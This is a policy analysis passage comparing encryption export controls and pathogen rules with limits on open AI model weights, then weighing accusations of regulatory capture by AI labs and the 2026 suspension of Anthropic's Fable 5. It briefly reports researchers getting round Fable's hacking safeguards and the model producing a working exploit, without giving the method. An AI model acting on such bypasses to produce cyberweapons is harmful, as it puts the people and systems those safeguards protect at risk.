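The US government has tried to restrict both encryption software and bacteria. These are closer to model weights than trucks or pills are, because anyone can copy software for free and bacteria copy themselves. The FDA could order unapproved colchicine off the market because somebody has to manufacture every pill.

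### Encryption and the 40-bit limit

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, but each extra binary digit, or bit, in the key doubles the number to try. Until 1996 American law classed most encryption software as a munition. Companies could sell encryption of any strength within the United States but needed a State Department licence to sell this software abroad. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, judged the risk of exporting it. From 1992 mass-market software could qualify for lighter controls if its keys were no longer than 40 bits.

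The committee behind the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) could find no analytical basis for the figure of 40 and thought it was probably a political compromise. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a 40-bit message in eight days, using one $83,000 computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. Trying every key at that speed takes

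2⁴⁰ / 830,000 ≈ 1.3 million seconds,

or 15 days. Trying every 56-bit key at the same speed would take about 2,750 years.

In 1993 the White House proposed another way for officials to read messages, the Clipper chip, which would give telephones strong encryption while the government stored a copy of each chip's key. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes how companies and privacy groups campaigned against the chip until the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw that ended the proposal in 1994. Officials then offered to let companies export stronger encryption if they kept copies of the keys. The government was using its power over exports to bargain for access to people's messages, which is the kind of leverage that critics of AI licensing fear.

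### Who lost sales, and who gained

Nobody managed to measure the sales that American companies lost because of encryption export controls. The National Research Council's committee estimated the affected market at anywhere from a few hundred million dollars a year to tens of billions. Lost sales were hard to count because foreign customers who expected a long wait for a licence might never contact an American company. And if a customer rejected a spreadsheet program because its encryption was weak, it was unclear whether to count the whole price as a loss caused by the controls. In one of the few clearer cases, the State Department held up an American bank's encryption for its branch in China because of China's human-rights record, and a Swiss firm won the contract.

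Foreign suppliers had not filled the gap left by American export limits by 1996. A security company counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, but few foreign companies built encryption into the programs that people already used for other work. Some of the later competition was free, including SSLeay, an encryption library that Eric Young and Tim Hudson wrote in Australia, beyond the reach of American export law. In 1998 other developers turned it into OpenSSL, which many of the world's web servers came to rely on.

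The committee concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad. It could not say by how much, because few Americans used encryption either, even though no law stopped them. Major foreign powers made their own encryption. The controls also gave the agencies a close look at American products, since companies had to explain how their software worked to export it.

Licensing also gave officials power over the companies. Some firms would criticize the controls to the committee only in confidence, because they feared officials would treat their next licence application unfavourably. Officials said they approved nearly all applications, but companies often didn't apply after being told informally that they would be refused. An AI agency could report a similarly high approval rate while developers quietly dropped models that its officials had informally discouraged.

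Small companies found the process hardest. They had no export lawyers or contacts in government, and the committee thought they were the most likely to leave encryption out of their products. Large companies also struggled with unpredictable decisions, and probably lost more money in total because they sold more abroad. Software trade associations representing many large vendors opposed the controls, so incumbents don't seem to have been seeking protection. The evidence on small firms comes from testimony rather than market shares, so it can't show whether the industry became more concentrated.

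The controls also weakened encryption at home. Netscape sold a browser with stronger encryption in shops but offered only a weak version online, because foreigners could download it. Far more Americans used the online version. Writing a second version cost relatively little, but marketing and supporting both cost much more, so many companies sold one weak version everywhere.

A developer of open weights couldn't easily offer separate domestic and export versions, because anything it publishes online is available abroad. In 1994 the State Department suggested to one person who asked that encryption software could go on a public site if its file name changed every few minutes and a notice limited it to American and Canadian users. Unless an export rule for weights allowed publication with similarly nominal safeguards, it would amount to a ban on publishing them at home.

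### From PGP to the end of the controls

Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and someone else posted it to an internet discussion group. By 1993 he was under criminal investigation for possible export violations. The Justice Department closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. The National Research Council's committee observed that two copies abroad would not have threatened national security, but 20 million might have.

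The State Department also let people export a textbook with encryption code printed in it, but not a disk containing the same code. Cryptographers objected that terrorists could type in the code from the book. The committee saw some logic in the decision, because typing takes work and introduces mistakes, but admitted that the controls looked ridiculous when pushed this far.

In February 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the US government. He argued that requiring a licence to publish it violated his freedom of speech. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code counted as speech, and in December that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. A panel of appeal judges agreed in May 1999, but the court withdrew their opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules,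 and the rehearing never took place. The case therefore left no binding appeal ruling on whether source code is speech, and whether model weights are speech is a separate question.

A 1996 executive order moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list, and in September 1999 the White House dropped nearly all limits on retail products. Kehl and colleagues credit pressure from industry and public-interest groups. A January 2000 rule let anyone publish encryption source code online after sending the government a notice with a copy or a web address.

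To qualify for the lighter controls, software also had to limit the keys that set up a connection to 512 bits. Many web servers still accepted such keys in 2015, after the law that had required them was gone. That year researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which someone between a browser and a server tricks them into using an "export-grade" key and then breaks it. David Adrian, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues, who described Logjam, spent a week on calculations for the most common 512-bit setting. They could then break a connection in about a minute, which exposed 7 per cent of the secure sites among the million most popular.

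This damage came from a requirement to build in a weakness. Requiring a remote off-switch in every AI model might create a similar flaw, but merely delaying the release of weights would not.

### Pathogens after the anthrax letters

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white-supremacist group, used a fake laboratory letterhead to open an account with a supplier of microbes, then ordered plague bacteria by phone. No law prohibited him from having the bacteria, according to *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015). Morse, a scientist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, helped design the first federal rules, which required laboratories to register before they sent or received certain pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, the FBI asked for a list of laboratories that held anthrax bacteria. The list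 was probably incomplete, because laboratories that had not sent or received the bacteria since 1997 did not have to register.

Laws that Congress passed in 2001 and 2002 require any laboratory that holds a select agent to register, secure the agent and accept inspections. Everyone with access must pass an FBI check. Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reported that the new rule would affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year.

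*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) used published papers to track research on anthrax and Ebola, and compared it with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules didn't cover. The study also counted papers per million dollars of American research funding, and Morse gives the figures. The last column is calculated from the other two.

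| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on the unregulated bacterium also became more expensive. After dividing by that increase, costs rose by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola. The rules may not explain all of the remaining rise, because, as Morse points out, the study didn't account for changes in the kind of research or for the rising cost of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Researchers did blame the rules. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some told Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, that paperwork had doubled the time their work took. At one army laboratory, clearing a newcomer took about a month in 1998 and six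 to nine months by 2010, partly because of the army's own additional rules.

Pathogen research did not become concentrated in a few gatekeeper institutions, though Dias and colleagues had expected it to. The numbers of papers, authors and participating organizations all grew after 2002. Authors came and went faster than in the comparison field, but Morse suggests some of those who left may have been graduate students who had finished their degrees. Joint papers with foreign scientists increased for Ebola and declined only for anthrax research that didn't use live, virulent bacteria.

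The rules might well have concentrated pathogen research if federal funding had stayed flat. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) describes a single programme, begun in 2003, that involved nearly 500 lead researchers at almost 300 institutions, most of them new to biodefence. Some laboratories may also have left the field before anyone counted them. Arturo Casadevall and David Relman, whom Morse cites, suggested that many curators destroyed their collections rather than register them, but nobody has good data on this.

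The number of registered institutions has since fallen from over 400 in 2012 to 230 at the end of 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces the rules. The number of people with access fell by about a third, to 8,902. The burden of the rules could explain these declines, but changes in funding or in the list of agents could explain them equally well. No one type of institution dominates. In 2024 universities held 36 per cent of registrations, state and local governments 29 per cent and commercial firms 17 per cent. Entry can be slow, however, and twelve of the fifteen applications for new registrations before the programme that year dated from earlier years.

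It is also hard to say how much the rules improved safety. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, but nobody knows how many there would have been without the rules. The anthrax in the 2001 letters apparently came from a federal laboratory, and people with some training can collect many of the listed agents from nature.

### How model weights compare

| | Encryption software | Select agents | Open weights |
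|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of copying | A download, or typing from a book | Grows from a small sample, with some skill | A download, though a very large one for the biggest models |
| Foreign supply | Plentiful in 1996, but rarely built into everyday software | Foreign laboratories and, for many agents, nature | Chinese developers make most of the widely used models |
| Harm one copy can do | Little | Potentially great, if someone can grow and spread it | Depends on the model's abilities and the user's aims |
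| Equipment needed | An ordinary computer | A laboratory and specialized equipment | Anything from a phone to several servers |

A government cannot recall model weights once they are public, just as it could not recall PGP. Downloading all 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 would take about 35 hours at 100 megabits a second. But recreating a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing, whereas a graduate student could write a good encryption program from published mathematics. A rule that stopped a model from first being published would therefore hold it back more effectively than export controls held back encryption. Pathogens may be getting harder to restrict, as laboratories learn to make viruses from genetic code. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, the select-agent rules already cover synthetic genetic material that can produce a listed virus.

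An American rule on open weights is unlikely to achieve the delay that the encryption controls did. American companies made more than half of the world's information-technology sales in the mid-1990s, so restricting them slowed everyone. Today such a rule would mainly hold back American developers while Chinese developers kept releasing their weights. In 1996, the National Research Council's committee warned that export controls could encourage foreign competitors over whom Washington had less influence. That objection is stronger now because the competitors already exist.

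A rule can tolerate more leaks when each copy can do less harm. The encryption controls could serve their purpose even if thousands of people got round them, as long as most foreign software stayed weak. With a contagious pathogen, a single theft could matter, although the National Research Council stresses that a pure culture is only the first step towards a weapon. A limit on releasing model weights could also tolerate leaks if it were meant to reduce common fraud, but not if it were meant to prevent a single catastrophic attack. Whether models make such an attack likely enough to justify a limit depends on the evidence about misuse.

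Governments can keep some control even after publication by restricting equipment. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if they target the right chokepoints. The chips needed to run the largest models are an obvious candidate, but controlling them would do little to limit models that run on a phone.

Although the technologies differ, the encryption case supports two of the critics' claims about licensing. Unpredictable decisions are hardest on companies without lawyers, and companies that need another licence are reluctant to criticize the agency that grants it. The pathogen case shows that costly rules don't always concentrate a field, but its laboratories share grants and write papers together, and don't compete for customers as AI companies do. A great deal of public money also helped that field grow, and universities that wanted to publish models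 under a similar rule would probably need comparable support.

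## Have AI companies used safety rules to hold back rivals?

The leading AI labs are accused of asking for safety rules because the rules would hurt cheaper rivals, whereas large software companies fought the encryption controls of the 1990s. Proving the accusation would require showing that a company sought a rule, that the rule favours the company over its rivals, and that the rule would have been different without the company's pressure. The last is the hardest to establish, because many groups lobby over any important rule and officials have their own reasons.

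### What people close to AI policy have seen

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues did 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They avoided interviewing anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They treated both overly weak and overly strict rules as possible results of regulatory capture.

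| Channel of influence | What companies do | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which risks and remedies officials discuss, for example by publishing voluntary standards that a law could copy | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meet officials in private or at dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund university research and researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold some facts and promote favourable ones | 9 |
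| Status | Rely on their standing as the people who build the technology | 7 |
| Media capture | Shape press coverage | 7 |

Most interviewees worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using AI policy against competitors, and two doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers had not yet built a business worth protecting. That reason no longer holds, since Kahn reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. That argument still holds for companies training frontier models, but not for those that fine-tune or host someone else's.

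A former congressional staffer described a motive closer to what the critics allege. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, because that costs it nothing extra and forces its competitors to catch up.

The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before the main American fights over AI bills. The researchers also showed interviewees a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some of the answers. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy by then.

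Later research also found more pressure against rules than for them. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 news articles about the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. It counted 249 instances of tactics that the researchers associate with regulatory capture. Disputed readings of existing law and claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common. The counts partly reflect what journalists chose to cover, and a researcher quoted in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* accepts that the study can't show that the tactics caused citizens to lose influence.

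*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments sent to American agencies about AI. Relative to their length, companies' comments cited less evidence than those from universities, governments and civil-society groups, whereas companies controlling what regulators know might be expected to supply a lot of technical evidence. The researchers found little sign that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. Companies may still influence regulators through direct advocacy, which was described as an important channel in 13 of the earlier interviews. Much of it takes place at private meetings and social events, which leave far fewer public records.

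### The letters of July 2026

Accusations that labs wanted rules to stop competitors intensified sharply in the summer of 2026. In April the White House promised to act against foreign companies, mainly Chinese, that were distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). In June Anthropic told the Senate Banking Committee that Alibaba had carried out the largest distillation campaign against it so far. By 12 July the White House was discussing an executive order on open models, according to Lambert's *6 months to live for open models* (2026). Lambert thought the order would probably cover only Chinese models and government users at first, and feared that wider limits would follow.

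Moonshot released Kimi K3 four days later. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctioning foreign companies that stole from American labs, and reporters heard that the administration might ban Chinese models. A White House official dismissed this as "baseless speculation", according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*.

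Nearly 200 start-ups wrote to President Trump and two of his officials through a new group, the Little Tech Association, to ask for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. One member, Suhail Doshi, predicted that a ban would instantly put hundreds of companies out of business and force the rest to buy from Anthropic. His number was a guess, but Chinese models do account for most of the open-weight traffic on the big gateways.

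On 24 July NVIDIA and Microsoft led a second letter, which defended open weights in general. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) pointed out that the letter mentioned neither China nor Moonshot. The first version from NVIDIA had 25 signatories, including Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, but none of the three incumbent labs.

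OpenAI and Google signed the NVIDIA letter over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Techdirt thinks they did so because coverage had begun to focus on their absence. The version on Microsoft's website now lists about 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, but not Anthropic. Vercel, Databricks, Mozilla and Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, also signed, so much of the public data on the use of open models comes from companies that have taken a side.

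This was a quick change of emphasis for OpenAI. Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* had reported that both labs were warning officials about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI and Google joined the letter without changes to its wording, so both endorsed its statement that relying on a few closed providers weakens competition. But signing did not commit them to much. The letter opposes "premature restrictions" and accepts that companies may need legal protection against unlawful copying of closed models.

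Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July. He wrote on the Anthropic website that a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models would not stop an authoritarian state from building better AI, and would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It would protect American AI companies from competition, he added, but that had never been his aim. He asked for three other things:

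- tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and action against smuggling;
- action against industrial-scale distillation;
- mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with less capable ones exempt.

Anthropic could gain from each of these even without a ban. A shortage of chips would slow its Chinese competitors. Limits on distillation would protect the closed labs' investment. Testing would burden Anthropic too, though less than it would burden developers that give their models away.

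Amodei nevertheless rejected a blanket ban, the measure that would have helped his company most directly. A lab that mainly wanted to remove cheap competitors could have kept quiet about a ban or praised it as a security measure. His rejection is some evidence against the accusation, but not very strong, because by then the White House had denied seriously considering a blanket ban and most of the industry had opposed one.

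### What the open side stands to gain

Many of the letter's signatories also had money at stake. Free models leave customers with more to spend on NVIDIA's chips. If a company pays $4 for a closed model to do a task that uses $1 of computing, a free model would let it buy four times as much computing for the same money. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on NVIDIA, so users of open models could become NVIDIA's main customers. Chip controls like those Amodei wants would also reduce NVIDIA's sales in China.

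Lambert argues that Microsoft and Meta have a business reason to publish weights because they sell things that become more valuable when AI is cheap. But Meta, which signed the letter, has kept the weights of its Muse Spark models private. Andreessen Horowitz led an investment in Mistral in 2023 and backs many start-ups that would pay more for AI if open models disappeared. It has also invested in OpenAI.

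Forlini suggests that OpenAI fears that officials will decide which models anyone can offer, after it had to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June. That fear could explain why OpenAI, a closed lab, opposed a ban on its competitors' models.

### The distillation dispute

David Sacks, who advises the president on science and technology, accused Anthropic of not wanting competition. He argued on a podcast that if Washington labelled Chinese open models as stolen goods, American companies would be afraid to build on them (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). His examples were the coding tool Cursor and the American start-up Thinking Machines, which had both trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further on their own data. The label could therefore deter use much as a ban would, even among American companies that had done nothing wrong.

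Lambert calls the campaign against distillation regulatory capture. He accepts that it may have begun with a real business concern, but says that every remedy under discussion would greatly benefit the companies asking for it. He also asks why a lab with such powerful AI can't secure its own service. He wrote this two weeks before Amodei rejected a ban, and his statement that Anthropic was "effectively" asking for one is a prediction about what its proposals would lead to. A remedy for a real harm would also benefit the companies harmed, as a law against shoplifting benefits shopkeepers.

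So it matters whether distillation was really helping the Chinese labs. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China (2026) cited federal investigations that also found proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. Techdirt was sceptical of the specific claim that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to make K3, because Fable 5 had come out so recently and had been offline for part of the time since.

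Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but fell behind, partly because American labs had become better at blocking distillation, according to an unnamed source in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). In October, Anthropic had stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The reported delay is the most useful evidence that distillation had been helping Z.ai, because blocking it would otherwise have made little difference to the release.

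This suggests that Anthropic's complaint was more than a pretext. But it also supports Lambert's view that the labs should deal with the problem themselves, because they seem to have slowed a rival without a new law against distillation. Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November.

### Which bills did the labs support?

In August 2026 Amodei answered Sacks more fully. According to Kahn, Amodei said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low training spending, or applied only to the most advanced models. The record in California mostly supports his account.

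SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have made developers of very expensive models write safety plans and undergo audits. Anthropic did not support the first version. It asked Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, to drop a proposed state agency and limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Wiener adopted several of its suggestions in August, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The changes weakened the bill for Anthropic's rivals as well as for Anthropic.

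OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. OpenAI said Congress should set such rules. Meta objected that developers would stop publishing models if they could be liable for what other people did with them. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator campaigned against the bill on behalf of small companies, and Wiener accused both of misrepresenting it. The opposition from OpenAI and Google, two of the three largest closed labs, is some evidence that the bill was not a scheme to protect those labs.

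Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove equally dangerous. Opponents had made almost the reverse complaint, that the bill would crush start-ups. They got the veto they wanted, but his stated reason is little evidence that they persuaded him.

Anthropic endorsed the successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. The law requires frontier developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. It doesn't require developers to get permission to release a model or to control copies that others have downloaded.

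Anthropic had published a safety framework in 2023, so the law fits the former staffer's description of a company that wants its own practices written into law. But OpenAI and Google had frameworks too, so the law gave Anthropic little advantage over its closest competitors. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed comparable federal or European arrangements, which would have reduced its paperwork.

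In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI backed different versions of a Massachusetts bill. According to Axios, Anthropic's preferred version required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without these requirements. Both companies sell closed models, so their shared interest in limiting open ones can't explain why they disagreed.

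Anthropic wants more than the state bills. Axios reports that it has also proposed a federal regulator, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, to screen advanced models before release. That would be much closer to licensing than SB 53 is. Exempting less capable models would spare most start-ups and universities, but not a small company that built an open-weight model near the frontier. So Amodei's answer is convincing for SB 53 but much less so for screening, whose effect would depend on what models had to do to pass.

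### Lobbying in Brussels

Europe provides better evidence of companies weakening a rule. In September 2022, OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. An earlier draft of the AI Act had suggested treating general-purpose AI as inherently high-risk, but the version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include this. Billy Perrigo reported this in *Time* that month, after the magazine obtained OpenAI's paper through a freedom-of-information request. Altman had also said in May that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, but he took it back two days later. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so the result can't be attributed to OpenAI alone.

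Mistral, the French open-weight developer, argued that strict duties on general-purpose models would hurt European companies. Cédric O, a former French minister who had helped found Mistral, advocated for the company. Two people interviewed by Wei and colleagues independently cited him as an example of the revolving door between government and industry. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct.

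They got only part of what they wanted. The final law kept binding duties but exempted open-source models from some of them, unless a model was powerful enough to pose a systemic risk. Two months after negotiators reached a deal, Mistral released its most capable model with closed weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Defending open weights had also helped a company that was about to sell a closed model. But France had its own reasons to want a national champion and might have taken the same position without Cédric O.

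### Money in Washington and the 2026 elections

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington more than doubled in 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. In 2024 Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying, compared with $1.8 million for OpenAI and $0.7 million for Anthropic. Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI, so the totals mainly show that OpenAI and Anthropic were still newcomers to lobbying.

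Election spending has since exceeded these sums. AI companies and a few of their leaders and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

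Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used federal election records to trace the two main political spending networks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors in the company funded Leading the Future, which started in August 2025. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reports that its backers want to block state AI rules. Public First, which supports tighter regulation, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on the condition that the money not be spent on elections.

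The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety bill and lost in June. By late October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races and had $34 million left, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). It had also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules. Most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

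These donations confirm that Anthropic wants more regulation and is willing to spend money to get it. On the other side, Andreessen Horowitz, a leading defender of open weights, joined the president of OpenAI in a network that opposed state regulation of AI in general. The donations therefore don't fit a contest between open and closed models.

### What the pressure changed

Almost nothing that the closed labs' critics feared in July had become law by December. In its August framework, the White House asks developers to submit closed models voluntarily for review and states that nothing in the framework restricts open models once they are public (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). By mid-October the Commerce Department had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation. In a letter his office published in July, Senator Tom Cotton proposed barring government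 contractors from using Chinese models, which is much narrower than a general ban.

A rule that Anthropic had asked for did take effect in November. It limits Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. If Moonshot lost this access entirely, the gap between its major releases could double to a year or more, according to The Business Times. The rule therefore favours Anthropic by slowing a competitor. But the United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, mainly for military reasons, and might well have closed this loophole without Anthropic asking.

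| Decision | Companies that wanted it | Would it favour them? | Evidence that they changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker version of SB 1047 | Anthropic | Yes | Strong, because the author adopted its suggestions |
| Veto of SB 1047 | OpenAI, Google, Meta, investors | Yes | Weak, because Newsom gave a different reason |
| SB 53 | Anthropic | Slightly | Weak |
| Lighter duties in the EU's AI Act | OpenAI, Mistral | Yes | Moderate, because the text moved their way |
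| Open models left out of the August framework | NVIDIA, Meta, start-ups | Yes | Weak, because officials had already denied planning a blanket ban |
| Chip rule of November 2026 | Anthropic | Yes | Weak |
| Government action on distillation | Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | None so far |

The public record shows that companies on both sides sought decisions in their favour. The best evidence that a company changed a rule comes from cases where the rule became weaker. No case yet meets all three conditions for counting as a safety rule that a lab used to hold back its rivals, though the chip rule comes closest.

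Anthropic was also badly placed to capture the federal government in 2026. The Pentagon had blacklisted it in February, the Commerce Department forced its best models offline in June, and one of its loudest critics was advising the president. Brockman, by contrast, had given $26 million to a pro-Trump super PAC, according to Forlini.

The labs can still influence officials by supplying information. The House Homeland Security Committee consulted frontier developers for its November report and repeated one developer's warning that a new Z.ai model could build complete cyberattacks. The government's standards institute had separately judged the model the most capable open-weight model for hacking, so the committee did not have to rely on the developer's claim. The committee also questioned companies that use Chinese models, including Airbnb and DoorDash. The labs had wanted penalties for illicit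 distillation, and the committee's recommendations include them.

Researchers may find it harder to trace such influence in Washington than *Time* did in Brussels. The White House does not plan to publish its August framework, so outsiders can't compare the text with what each company requested.

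## Do controls on release give governments power over who may use AI?

The White House finished its unpublished framework after a summer in which officials took two of the most capable American models offline and held back a third. Congress had given them no explicit power to license AI models, and they instead used export law and direct requests to companies. For a few weeks, they decided which organizations could use some of the world's best AI.

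### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, several departments develop secret tests of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days with such a model before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom developers and officials choose together. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or set a deadline for releasing the model to everyone else.

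Under section 3(c), none of this authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models, including for their publication. But section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards against hacking and was available to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organizations working on cyberdefence. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It applied to foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Anthropic switched off both models for all customers within hours.

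Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it had refused. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique exposed only minor, known weaknesses in software. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the one working exploit that Fable had written. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, customers who lost Fable could still get this ability from a Chinese developer.

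The department had sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. The department doesn't have to invite public comment first, as it usually would for a new regulation. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but according to Rozenshtein, nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered all foreigners. For foreigners inside the United States, the rules also apply only if technology is "released" to them. Someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

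The department could argue that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation. But people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules don't treat handing over the finished program as a release. Rozenshtein finds the department's case more plausible, at least for answers that would help someone build a cyberweapon. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, because the law had not traditionally covered it.

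The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June, and the controls ended a week later. A legally uncertain power can still be effective, because companies lose business every day they wait for a ruling.

On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let organizations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again and allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to work with it. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day.

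Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, along with staff and computing power to test them. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a term that could cover far more than resistance to hackers.

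### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

On 25 June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The next day OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 partners, and officials had to approve each one. The company had expected to stagger the release but not to face restrictions this severe, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

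In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI argued that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyberdefenders. OpenAI complied because it thought doing so was the fastest way to a general release. The administration cleared that release by 8 July.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use the model |
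|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce Department requires a licence for foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce Department exempts listed organizations | Mythos 5: the listed organizations. Fable 5: no customers |
| 26 June | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 | About 20 partners |
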